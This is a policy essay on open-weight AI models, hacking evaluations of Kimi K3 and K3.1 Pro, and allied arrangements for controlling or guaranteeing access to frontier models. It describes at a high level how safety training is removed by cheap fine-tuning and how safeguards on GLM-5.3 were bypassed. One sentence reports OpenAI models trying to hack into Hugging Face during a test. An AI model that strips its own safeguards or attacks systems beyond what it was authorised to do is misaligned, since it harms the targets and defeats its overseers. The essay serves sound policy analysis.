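Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights of some of their best models as well as their papers, so a buyer refused by every American company can download a strong model the same day. As of December 2026, the most capable open-weight model is Chinese, and a coalition of democracies has no direct control over when Chinese developers release the next one.

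### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A company that hosts its model can filter requests, ban customers, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Users can then run the model on private machines, where nobody else sees their requests.

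A downloaded model may still refuse harmful requests if its developer trained it to, but users can undo that training. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's service for customising models, so hosted models are vulnerable too, but OpenAI can inspect what customers submit to that service or close it.

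Licences do little to restrict the use of open-weight models. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, but the company can enforce the terms only against users it can identify and sue.

The main practical obstacle to running a large open-weight model like Kimi K3 is its size. At one byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights would fit on a portable drive, but a user would need about 35 Nvidia H100 chips just to hold them in memory. Few hobbyists have that many chips, but any government could get them, so an open release of this size is more useful to a hostile state than to a lone criminal.

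Once a model's weights are openly released, a coalition cannot withdraw them, so withholding a better model denies adversaries only the difference in capability between the two. Once an equally good open-weight model appears, the restriction costs the coalition's companies sales and denies adversaries very little, so it should probably lapse.

The months before that can still be valuable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners Anthropic selected for early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

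### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking ability and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Their first test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The early stages include crashing the program, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

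The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32% on a set of 41 hacking tasks, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not achieve code execution in any of the tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Its score therefore came entirely from partial progress, which is much less useful to an attacker than 32% suggests.

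The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven.

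UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and the model's overall hacking rating rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built in a route through it. The one complete attack therefore shows that Kimi K3 can break into a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it a way in.

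The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A malicious customer of those models would normally face filters, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The practical gap between Kimi K3 and the American models was therefore probably smaller for such a customer than the scores imply.

### The gap in December 2026

Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has closed much of that distance. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that on one of them Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and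 Mythos 5 not at all. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but they suggest that the two are close.

Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, so an attacker could afford several failures. At a success rate of three in ten, five attempts would give an 83% chance of getting in at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the failures, though a well-defended company might.

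Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the US government barred foreigners from using in June. These tests suggest that, if the ban had lasted, it would have kept this level of hacking ability from adversaries for at most 148 days, from the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June to the release of Kimi's weights. It would not have affected later models. Two newer OpenAI models have completed AISI's hardest network, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 did. Withholding the newest models could therefore still delay adversaries for some time.

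The gap in general ability is shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between an open-weight model's release and that of the first publicly available closed model with an equal score on one index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Any single figure therefore goes out of date quickly.

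Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, which it claimed rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, without releasing the weights. A buyer shut out of American services could still pay to use it. If Alibaba's claim is right, the gap between that buyer and users of American models may be smaller than Raschka's figure.

Other groups use different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's similar index for hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks each kind of model can finish.

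| Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December | Raschka |
| General ability | The best at each date since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | Leading models | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
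| Hacking, several tests combined | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Long tasks tend to show a larger gap between models because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish a 32-step attack about half the time, if one mistake ruined the attack. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish about a fifth of the time, though the two would look almost equally good on a single step.

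The measured gap also depends on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests or accidentally train on the answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed by so much on hacking.

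A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the frontier was moving. AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open-weight model even slightly weaker than those two would count as matching only a model from February.

A coalition should therefore look at the gap in the ability it is worried about. For a rule about hacking, it should use AISI's estimate of the usual lag, which is still four to seven months, rather than Kimi's 64 days. These estimates exclude unreleased models, so a government with early access to an American lab's next model has a longer lead than the table shows.

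### Whether restriction pushes users towards open models

Gomes argues that restricting access can undermine safety if people have no supervised alternative. People who lose a hosted service still have work to do, so some will turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or a model on their own machines. Their activity will then move from services that keep records to places where nobody monitors it.

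A coalition could lose one way of detecting attacks like the one on about thirty organisations in 2025. Anthropic detected that attack because the attackers were using its hosted model. If they had run an open-weight model themselves, no AI company would have seen their requests.

The evidence that this shift makes people less safe is weaker. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples suggest that people evade bans, but they don't show that the evasion led to more harm.

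The argument is most convincing for allies and ordinary customers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a hedge for countries that could lose access to American AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Claude Fable 5 does. Defenders also use open-weight models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used them in July 2026 to help fend off OpenAI models that tried to hack into the company during a test.

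The argument is less convincing for a hostile intelligence service, which would prefer not to be monitored. The attackers of 2025 presumably accepted Anthropic's monitoring because its model was better than anything they could run privately. As open-weight models improve, such attackers will have less reason to accept monitoring, whether or not a coalition restricts hosted access.

Gomes would put the controls in the chips instead. Features in each chip could verify what it was being used for and limit large unregistered computing jobs, and an international body would have a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. But it would be hard to bring chips already in use into such a system, and China would have to agree to put similar features in Huawei's chips.

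### A threshold for releasing weights

Allies could answer Gomes by restricting only the most dangerous open-weight models. For example, they could require a developer whose model completes "The Last Ones" to keep the weights private for six months. In the meantime, customers could use the hosted model, and defenders could use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. This rule would not affect the small model Mozilla describes, which diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on East African farmers' phones.

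The threshold should depend on what a model can do, because a limit on training computation, like the Diffusion Rule's, misses small distilled models. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness, since it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. Its developer then has extra duties but can still release the model. Gomes notes that removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computation, so the most dangerous changes fall below any such threshold. A test of hacking ability could still miss abilities that users add after release.

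Developers can also change what a model learns. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which cut its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October. Users cannot simply switch off this safeguard, but the model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

The United States has not limited open releases. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models, and Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

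Restricting only allied developers' open-weight releases would barely affect adversaries while the leading releases are Chinese. Amazon released Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If the US government had blocked Ergo's release, a Russian institute could have downloaded Kimi instead and had a better model. Those most likely to miss Ergo would have been organizations that don't trust Chinese models, such as a Polish ministry or an American hospital.

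The coalition could also stop its companies from hosting Chinese models or offering them for download. This would reduce use of the models in allied countries, but Chinese sites could still offer the weights to everyone else.

An allied threshold would matter much more if China adopted one too. There is a little evidence that Chinese developers might accept some limits. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly done so, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks.

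However, screening and monitoring work only while Z.ai hosts the model. After the release, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards on open-weight models barely hindered its testing.

China and the United States share an interest in keeping powerful hacking tools from criminals, so a narrow agreement on models with strong hacking abilities is conceivable. Such an agreement would not delay China itself, though it would restrict everyone else, including Russia unless Beijing made an exception.

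### Beijing's own controls

Beijing has its own reasons to stop releasing open-weight models. In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry led talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the talks covered both closed and more open models. Officials also discussed making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. Two sources said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China.

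Chinese legal experts had proposed a threshold of their own in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to notify the authorities, while more advanced technology would face a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay private or within China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, which shows official interest but not a decision.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry formally proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would not cover access through APIs, websites or apps, so a company in Jakarta could keep sending requests to a model in Hangzhou.

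China's approach is almost the reverse of what the US government did in June, when it cut off hosted access to two models. Alibaba and DeepSeek can keep their foreign customers, while the Chinese state gets more control over the technology.

The proposal is less clear about future open releases. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which implies that some new releases would need a licence. The proposal did not stop Moonshot, the leading Chinese lab, from releasing the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, during the ministry's comment period, which ended on 15 November.

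If China limited new open-weight releases, the coalition would gain some time against Russia, but existing copies of Kimi would keep working. Russia could also still use hosted Chinese models on whatever terms Beijing set. The coalition's ability to restrict Russia's access would then depend partly on China, whose access it was also trying to restrict.

### The offer to developing countries

China also presents itself as the more generous supplier. On 17 June 2026, five days after the American directive, its top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that China was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that China offers developing countries cheap or free models. Meanwhile, the G7, a group of rich democracies, was discussing access to American models for "trusted partners".

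The offer appeals to governments unsure whether Washington would count them as trusted. If Kenya's health ministry downloads a Chinese model and adapts it to Swahili, neither Washington nor Beijing can take that copy away. Chinese models are also often cheap to run. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

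But a free model is of limited use without chips to run it on. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI relies on. Other countries can run smaller models on ordinary servers, but to use the largest Chinese models, many would have to rent computing power abroad or send requests to a Chinese company.

A country that took the second route would depend on China much as Anthropic's foreign customers depended on the United States in June. October's exemption for hosted access makes it easy for Beijing to offer this arrangement, but Beijing could later withdraw it. The ministry in Nairobi would be safer with its own copy of the model, even one a few months behind.

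## Coalitions, membership and guarantees of access for allies

The US government can end its allies' access to American models, much as China's could cut off Kenya's health ministry if it relied on a hosted Chinese model. The shutdown of June 2026 showed how quickly that can happen. Allied governments have since signed several declarations on AI, but none binds Washington not to cut them off again.

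The table compares five arrangements that could grow into a joint regime. All of them rest on political statements, so a government could ignore one without breaking any law. AUKUS gives its members a legal exemption, but only for listed military technology.

| Arrangement | Members | What it restricts or promises | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 countries, plus the EU and Taiwan | Restricts nothing; promises joint work on supply chains | Mostly the US State Department |
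| San Francisco Declaration | The United States and nine other Pax Silica members | Promises to protect sensitive technology from theft and illicit transfer | Each government, under its own law |
| G7 "trusted partners" | Undecided | Would have given some allies access to restricted American models | The US Commerce Department |
| Five Country Ministerial | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States | Promises work with industry on "timely access" to frontier models | Each government, with the companies |
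| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Promises safety testing and warnings; excludes nobody | National authorities and the developers |

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to build AI supply chains that depend less on China. Its allies Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore adopted the founding declaration with it. Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing. The initiative covers minerals, energy, chips, data centres and shipping. Its architect, the State Department official Jacob Helberg, told the Hudson Institute that America's opponents were weaponising supply chains and that "dependency is being used as a leash", a complaint many allies could have made about American models in June.

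Pax Silica recruits countries for what they can supply. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) lists chipmaking expertise in Japan and South Korea, minerals in Australia, and energy and capital in the Gulf. It also finds that the initiative puts more emphasis on making deals than the Biden administration did, and less on restricting access to frontier AI. Members get "concierge" help buying American AI products, but their own companies appear to be ineligible for the consortiums the Commerce Department is assembling to export those products.

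The group grew quickly. By its second summit, in June 2026, it included 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* by Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America. The Netherlands joined that month after holding out for half a year, but Canada and Mexico had still not joined. Thirty-five countries also signed a statement on AI at the summit. It commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

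Europe joined with some reluctance. The European Commission stressed that the Pax Silica declaration was a political statement with no legal force. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

Bean supports Pax Silica but found few tangible results by the summer. In August, the State Department offered up to $50 million for a project that would use AI to check cargo passing through Panama, which might help catch smuggled chips. The largest project, an industrial and data hub in the Philippines, has drawn protests from farmers, students and activists who fear it will strain water and electricity supplies and displace Indigenous people, according to Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*.

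### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed a more specific text in San Francisco. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Their definition of sensitive technology includes software and knowledge as well as goods. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the definition singles out technologies whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could bring a military or intelligence advantage.

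Stolen model weights would clearly fit that description, and distillation through fake accounts probably would too. It is less clear how the signatories would treat a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that legally buys an American model's answers under its own name. Some of the ten governments might call this acquisition by a hostile actor, even though it wouldn't be theft.

The declaration leaves such questions to its members. It calls for stronger enforcement of national policies, but it has no common list of controlled technologies, as 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out. If Japan decided that a model was too dangerous to export and South Korea disagreed, each could follow its own judgement and remain in good standing. Radar Digital notes that any specific measures will depend on later decisions.

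Those decisions may come from the five working groups, which cover innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure hubs for trade, and security and resilience. Only the last group is an obvious place to negotiate controls on models. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that the declaration does not specify how the governments will carry out their commitments or how people outside government can judge the results.

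More signatures may follow. The Financial Times reported on 16 November that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign that week. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily on 25 November, still listed only the United States and nine others. Some EU governments think Washington's rules are too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to set technology policy. The Dutch signature would matter most because of ASML, and the Dutch government was by then resisting the MATCH Act.

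### Autocratic members and Beijing's objection

Amodei's proposed coalition would admit only countries that renounce AI-powered repression. Pax Silica is much less selective. Its members include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both hereditary monarchies, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists Kazakhstan, an authoritarian state.

How much this matters depends on the coalition's purpose. If it mainly wants to keep chips and model weights from China and Russia, it is better off with a Gulf data centre that follows agreed security rules than with one that follows none. Kazakhstan would be a riskier partner even for that purpose, because it borders both countries and belongs to a customs union with Russia. Servers that reach Almaty can travel on to Russia without passing a normal customs post.

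If the coalition also wants to prevent AI-powered repression, its autocratic members are a serious problem. A model that sorts intercepted messages works as well for a Gulf security service as for a Chinese one. Including autocracies also makes it harder to ask Dutch or Korean companies to give up sales for the sake of democracy.

China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration on 16 November. A spokesman said that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily argued that excluding China would "only raise costs and slow innovation".

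The complaint about exclusion is fairer than the one about ideology, which is weak given who the members are. The declaration does not name China, but its language about economic coercion and non-market practices leaves little doubt that China is the target. China also weakened its position by proposing its own AI export controls a month earlier.

In June, Ding Chun, who directs the Center for European Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that members could become subject to American rules that apply outside the United States, and that Washington might push them to buy American products. The first worry is close to what Dutch ministers have been saying about the MATCH Act.

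### What the G7 discussed

The G7 has come closest to discussing a guarantee of access. Its leaders met in Evian, France, on 15 June, three days after Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites diplomats who said the leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Some delegates had raised the idea with Commerce Secretary Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner.

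One of the diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies. That choice would make a big difference to ordinary users. A hospital in Leipzig might qualify automatically if Germany were the trusted partner, but if the partner were Siemens, the hospital would have no access unless Washington approved its application.

French officials worried about attacks using advanced AI models, but also that allies would lack the models they needed to defend their own energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026). No European bank had access to Mythos at the time, although security experts feared that models like it could speed up attacks on banks. President Emmanuel Macron discussed options with Amodei and planned to push for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI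 Models* (2026).

On the last day, the leaders discussed access to frontier models with the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The G7 Research Group describes this as a first for the G7. Amodei had set out a plan for a coalition that month. Anthropic also had a more immediate interest in an exemption, because the ban had left its two best models with no customers.

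On 17 June, Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron expected progress within weeks. Washington then withdrew the directive on 30 June, which removed most of the urgency, and the G7 has not announced a trusted-partner scheme. Its digital ministers took up frontier AI again on 20 October, mainly discussing how to manage risks and share information about incidents. A high-level group to coordinate the G7's work was only one option they considered, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

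### The Five Countries' promise of timely access

The interior and security ministers of a smaller group (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Their communiqué, the Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), commits them to work with industry on shared security priorities, "including enabling timely access to frontier models".

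The commitment does not define "timely" or say who must give access to whom. A British minister could read it as a promise that the United States won't cut off Britain's access again, while an American official could read it as a promise that all five governments will press companies to let government security agencies test new models early. The second reading fits the sentence better, because the commitment is to deeper collaboration with industry.

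The ministers who signed it also lack the authority in Washington to rule out another directive like the one in June. The Commerce Department issued that directive, and it was not among the ministries in Sydney. A guarantee would need Commerce's agreement, and probably the president's.

The ministers also discussed which model features might call for extra government scrutiny, and compared lessons from exercises in which officials rehearse responding to an AI emergency. These discussions may be more useful than the line about access, because if the five governments agreed in advance on what makes a model dangerous, the other four would at least be less surprised by an American order.

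### The Paris Declaration

In November France gathered another group to address a separate problem, AI safety and security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The US government did not sign, but nine companies did, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI.

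The signatories want AI that is "widely available to all". They promise common methods for testing frontier models, a public collection of test results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also commit to being able to shut down models within their control, including during training. None of this depends on a country's alliances, and a Chinese developer could adopt all of it.

Only Britain and Japan signed both the Paris text and the San Francisco one, which came six days later. The two are compatible in principle, since a government can share safety tests with everyone and still keep model weights from China. In practice, they could conflict over what to publish. A detailed method for getting past a model's safeguards helps other developers test their own models, but also helps attackers. The Paris signatories agreed to publish only "non-sensitive" findings, so each government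 still has to decide what is sensitive.

### The bargain allies want

Several allies have reason to want firmer guarantees than these. The Australian government and a few of the country's companies had gained access to an earlier Mythos model only a week before the June shutdown, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Five Eyes Alliance Declares AI Is the Best Way to Combat Increasingly* (2026). The law firm concluded that relying on models the US government controls would leave Australia vulnerable.

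A fair bargain would probably give allies notice, assured access and a say in what gets restricted. In return, allies would match American controls on adversaries. No government has published such an offer in full, but each part has some precedent.

Advance notice of a cutoff is the smallest guarantee allies could ask for. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with Lutnick's letter in June, so its customers had no time to prepare. An agreement might give a hospital in Lyon 30 days to move its work to another model. But Washington would insist on an exception for emergencies, and would probably have treated June as one. A promise to keep the previous generation of models running might be easier to make. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available in June, but only because the letter covered just the two newer models.

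To assure access, the Commerce Department could give countries with matching controls a licence exception for frontier models, as it already does for some quantum computers. But an is-informed letter can rule out licence exceptions, so the department would also have to limit its use of such letters against partners.

A copy of the weights in a data centre that the ally controls would be a much stronger guarantee, because Washington could not switch it off with a letter. It would be much harder to get, since American officials would worry that Chinese spies might find a ministry's data centre in The Hague easier to enter than Anthropic's own. Washington would also keep some leverage, because the copy would fall behind newer models within months unless the developer kept sending new ones.

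Allies might like a veto over listings, as CoCom's members had over exceptions, but Washington is unlikely to let them block an order it wants to issue the same evening. It might accept shared criteria instead. British and American testers assessed Kimi K3 together in July, so the two governments can already agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability, but they would still have to decide what score is too high.

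Allies would find it difficult to match American restrictions in exchange for access. Most can control exports of weights, but their laws barely cover hosted access, so restricting it would take new legislation. The United States could grant access in a day, but a parliament might need a year to pass that legislation. Washington could therefore open access in stages, for example when a government introduces its bill and again when the law takes effect.

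It is also unclear how badly Washington wants the deal. Lutnick's stated reasons for easing the June order concerned Anthropic's conduct, so there is little sign that allied complaints changed his mind. Allies also differ in bargaining power. The Netherlands can offer or withhold cooperation on lithography machines, but New Zealand has no comparable product.

### An earlier promise that Congress broke

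Britain has lost access to a shared American technology before. In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt signed a secret agreement in Quebec that joined Britain's work on the atomic bomb to the Manhattan Project. The agreement gave Britain more than today's allies are asking for, because neither country could use the bomb against third parties or give them information about it without the other's consent.

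Congress did not know about the agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. The Act barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had made the US government more eager to pool resources.

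A promise of AI access based only on a letter from the commerce secretary would be just as fragile. A treaty or a statute would be more durable, though it would take longer to secure and Congress could still change it. The British case also suggests that an ally gets better terms once it has something of its own to share.

### European and British plans for independence

Europe is investing in AI partly for that reason. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In its AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, Britain aimed to expand public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030. The government also set up a unit to support British AI companies.

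If each chip in a European gigafactory performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the gigafactory could train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's old threshold, in about a month. But American companies have already trained models with more computation than that, and they are still expanding. One gigafactory could keep a European developer close to the frontier, but would not be enough for it to lead.

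The plans also leave Europe dependent on another American product, because most of the chips would come from Nvidia. The US government can restrict chip shipments more easily than access to hosted models, since export law clearly covers shipments. But chips already installed in Europe would keep working, so a new US restriction would slow European AI rather than stop it overnight.

Open-weight models, which University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski recommend as a hedge, are a much cheaper safeguard against a cutoff. A ministry would have to test its software with such a model beforehand, because a hurried switch could break a service that people rely on. It would also have to decide whether to trust Chinese models. It could sensibly use a hosted American model for daily work and keep an open-weight one installed as a backup.

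An ally with no AI model of its own cannot undercut American companies by selling to an adversary, so the United States has less reason to compensate it for joining a joint restriction. If Europe's plans for AI independence succeed, the United States will have to take European governments more seriously, but it will also have to keep more suppliers from selling to adversaries.

### Building frontier models together

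In 2025, the British researcher Haydn Belfield proposed that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together in a large public-private partnership, making the allies partners in frontier AI instead of customers. The proposal also included an international agency to check countries' AI regulations and an agreement to keep advanced chips from countries whose regulations failed the check. Access to chips would be the main incentive to join.

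Belfield argues that such a project would be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by a single state or company. A government that had paid for part of a model and sent engineers to help build it would also have a much better claim to use it than a government that had bought a subscription.

Countries that join shared projects can still be cut off from them. Turkey helped pay for the development of the F-35 fighter, and Turkish companies made hundreds of its parts, but the United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey lost its planes after a public dispute that had lasted about two years, so it had far more notice than the 90 minutes given in June.

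The companies are a bigger obstacle, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to hand over or merge their most valuable work, and competition between them is part of the reason American models lead. The partnership would also need an exemption from the deemed-export rules, or at least a licence, before a French engineer could open a controlled file in California. China would probably find a single American-led project backed by allied governments more threatening than three rival companies.

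### Models graded by country

A less ambitious approach would offer different versions of a model to different countries. Close allies might get the full model, other partners a version that refuses to look for software vulnerabilities, and other countries last year's model. Designated adversaries would get nothing. Anthropic already gives different customers different levels of access with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

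In the 1990s the United States limited the strength of encryption in software sold abroad, so Netscape made two versions of its web browser. Americans got 128-bit encryption keys, and foreigners got keys with only 40 secret bits. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez took eight days to break a message protected by the weaker version, using spare time on about 120 computers. Hostile governments could write strong encryption for themselves, so the limits mostly exposed ordinary foreign customers. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade encryption, which attackers could exploit.

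Graded AI could leave allies exposed in a similar way. If a Brazilian bank's model refuses to look for vulnerabilities, the bank cannot use it to check its own systems, but an attacker can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and use it to look for weaknesses in them. Offering a version weaker than the best open-weight model therefore protects nobody and gives customers a reason to switch to the Chinese model.

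The availability of open-weight models puts a rough limit on how long a coalition could make second-tier countries wait. The best of these models usually trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. If Brazil, for example, had to wait two months for an American model, defenders in the top tier would get a head start, and Brazil would still be better off with the American model than with an open-weight one. If the delay were eight months, Brazil would probably have done better to download an open-weight model such as Kimi.

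The developer of a hosted model can move a customer to a better version at any time, which is one advantage over Netscape's browser. A government that passed a new export law could have the full model the same day. But a reseller in a top-tier country could pass along requests from customers in a lower tier, as resellers already do for Chinese labs.

Resentment among partner countries may be a bigger problem than leakage. The Atlantic Council reports that India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates objected to the Diffusion Rule because it treated them as countries to keep at least a generation behind the frontier. All three have signed the San Francisco Declaration. If a grading system demoted them again, the coalition could lose three of its ten members.

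Grading access by safeguards is more promising than grading it by nationality alone. A water company in Manila that proved its identity and accepted monitoring could use the full model to test its own systems, while an anonymous customer in Toronto would get a filtered version. This would take more work than sorting customers by country, but it would address the risk more directly.

### Whether Washington could trade the restrictions away

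Allies that match American controls also have to worry that the United States will bargain with China without consulting them. President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen within days of the San Francisco signing, and Maxwell reports that AI and technology trade were among the issues between them. Washington has made such a bargain before, when it suspended the Affiliates Rule. The American and Chinese suspensions both expire on 10 January 2027, so the two governments will soon have to decide whether to extend or replace them.

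Trump could bargain away some restrictions much more easily than others. The Commerce Department can relax its rules on chips, approve more licences or take companies off the Entity List. It cannot make Anthropic sell to Chinese companies or license ASML's exports, which is up to the Dutch government. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the president will also have less freedom to bargain over chipmaking equipment. Washington has no general restriction on AI models that it could offer to lift.

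A trade could still benefit the coalition, as Salib's proposal assumes. For example, China might agree that its developers would keep the weights of models with strong hacking skills private for six months, in return for a fixed number of Nvidia chips. If inspectors could verify compliance, allied hospitals and banks would be safer because criminals would lose early access to the best free hacking tools. Selling the same chips in exchange for soybean purchases would not provide this protection.

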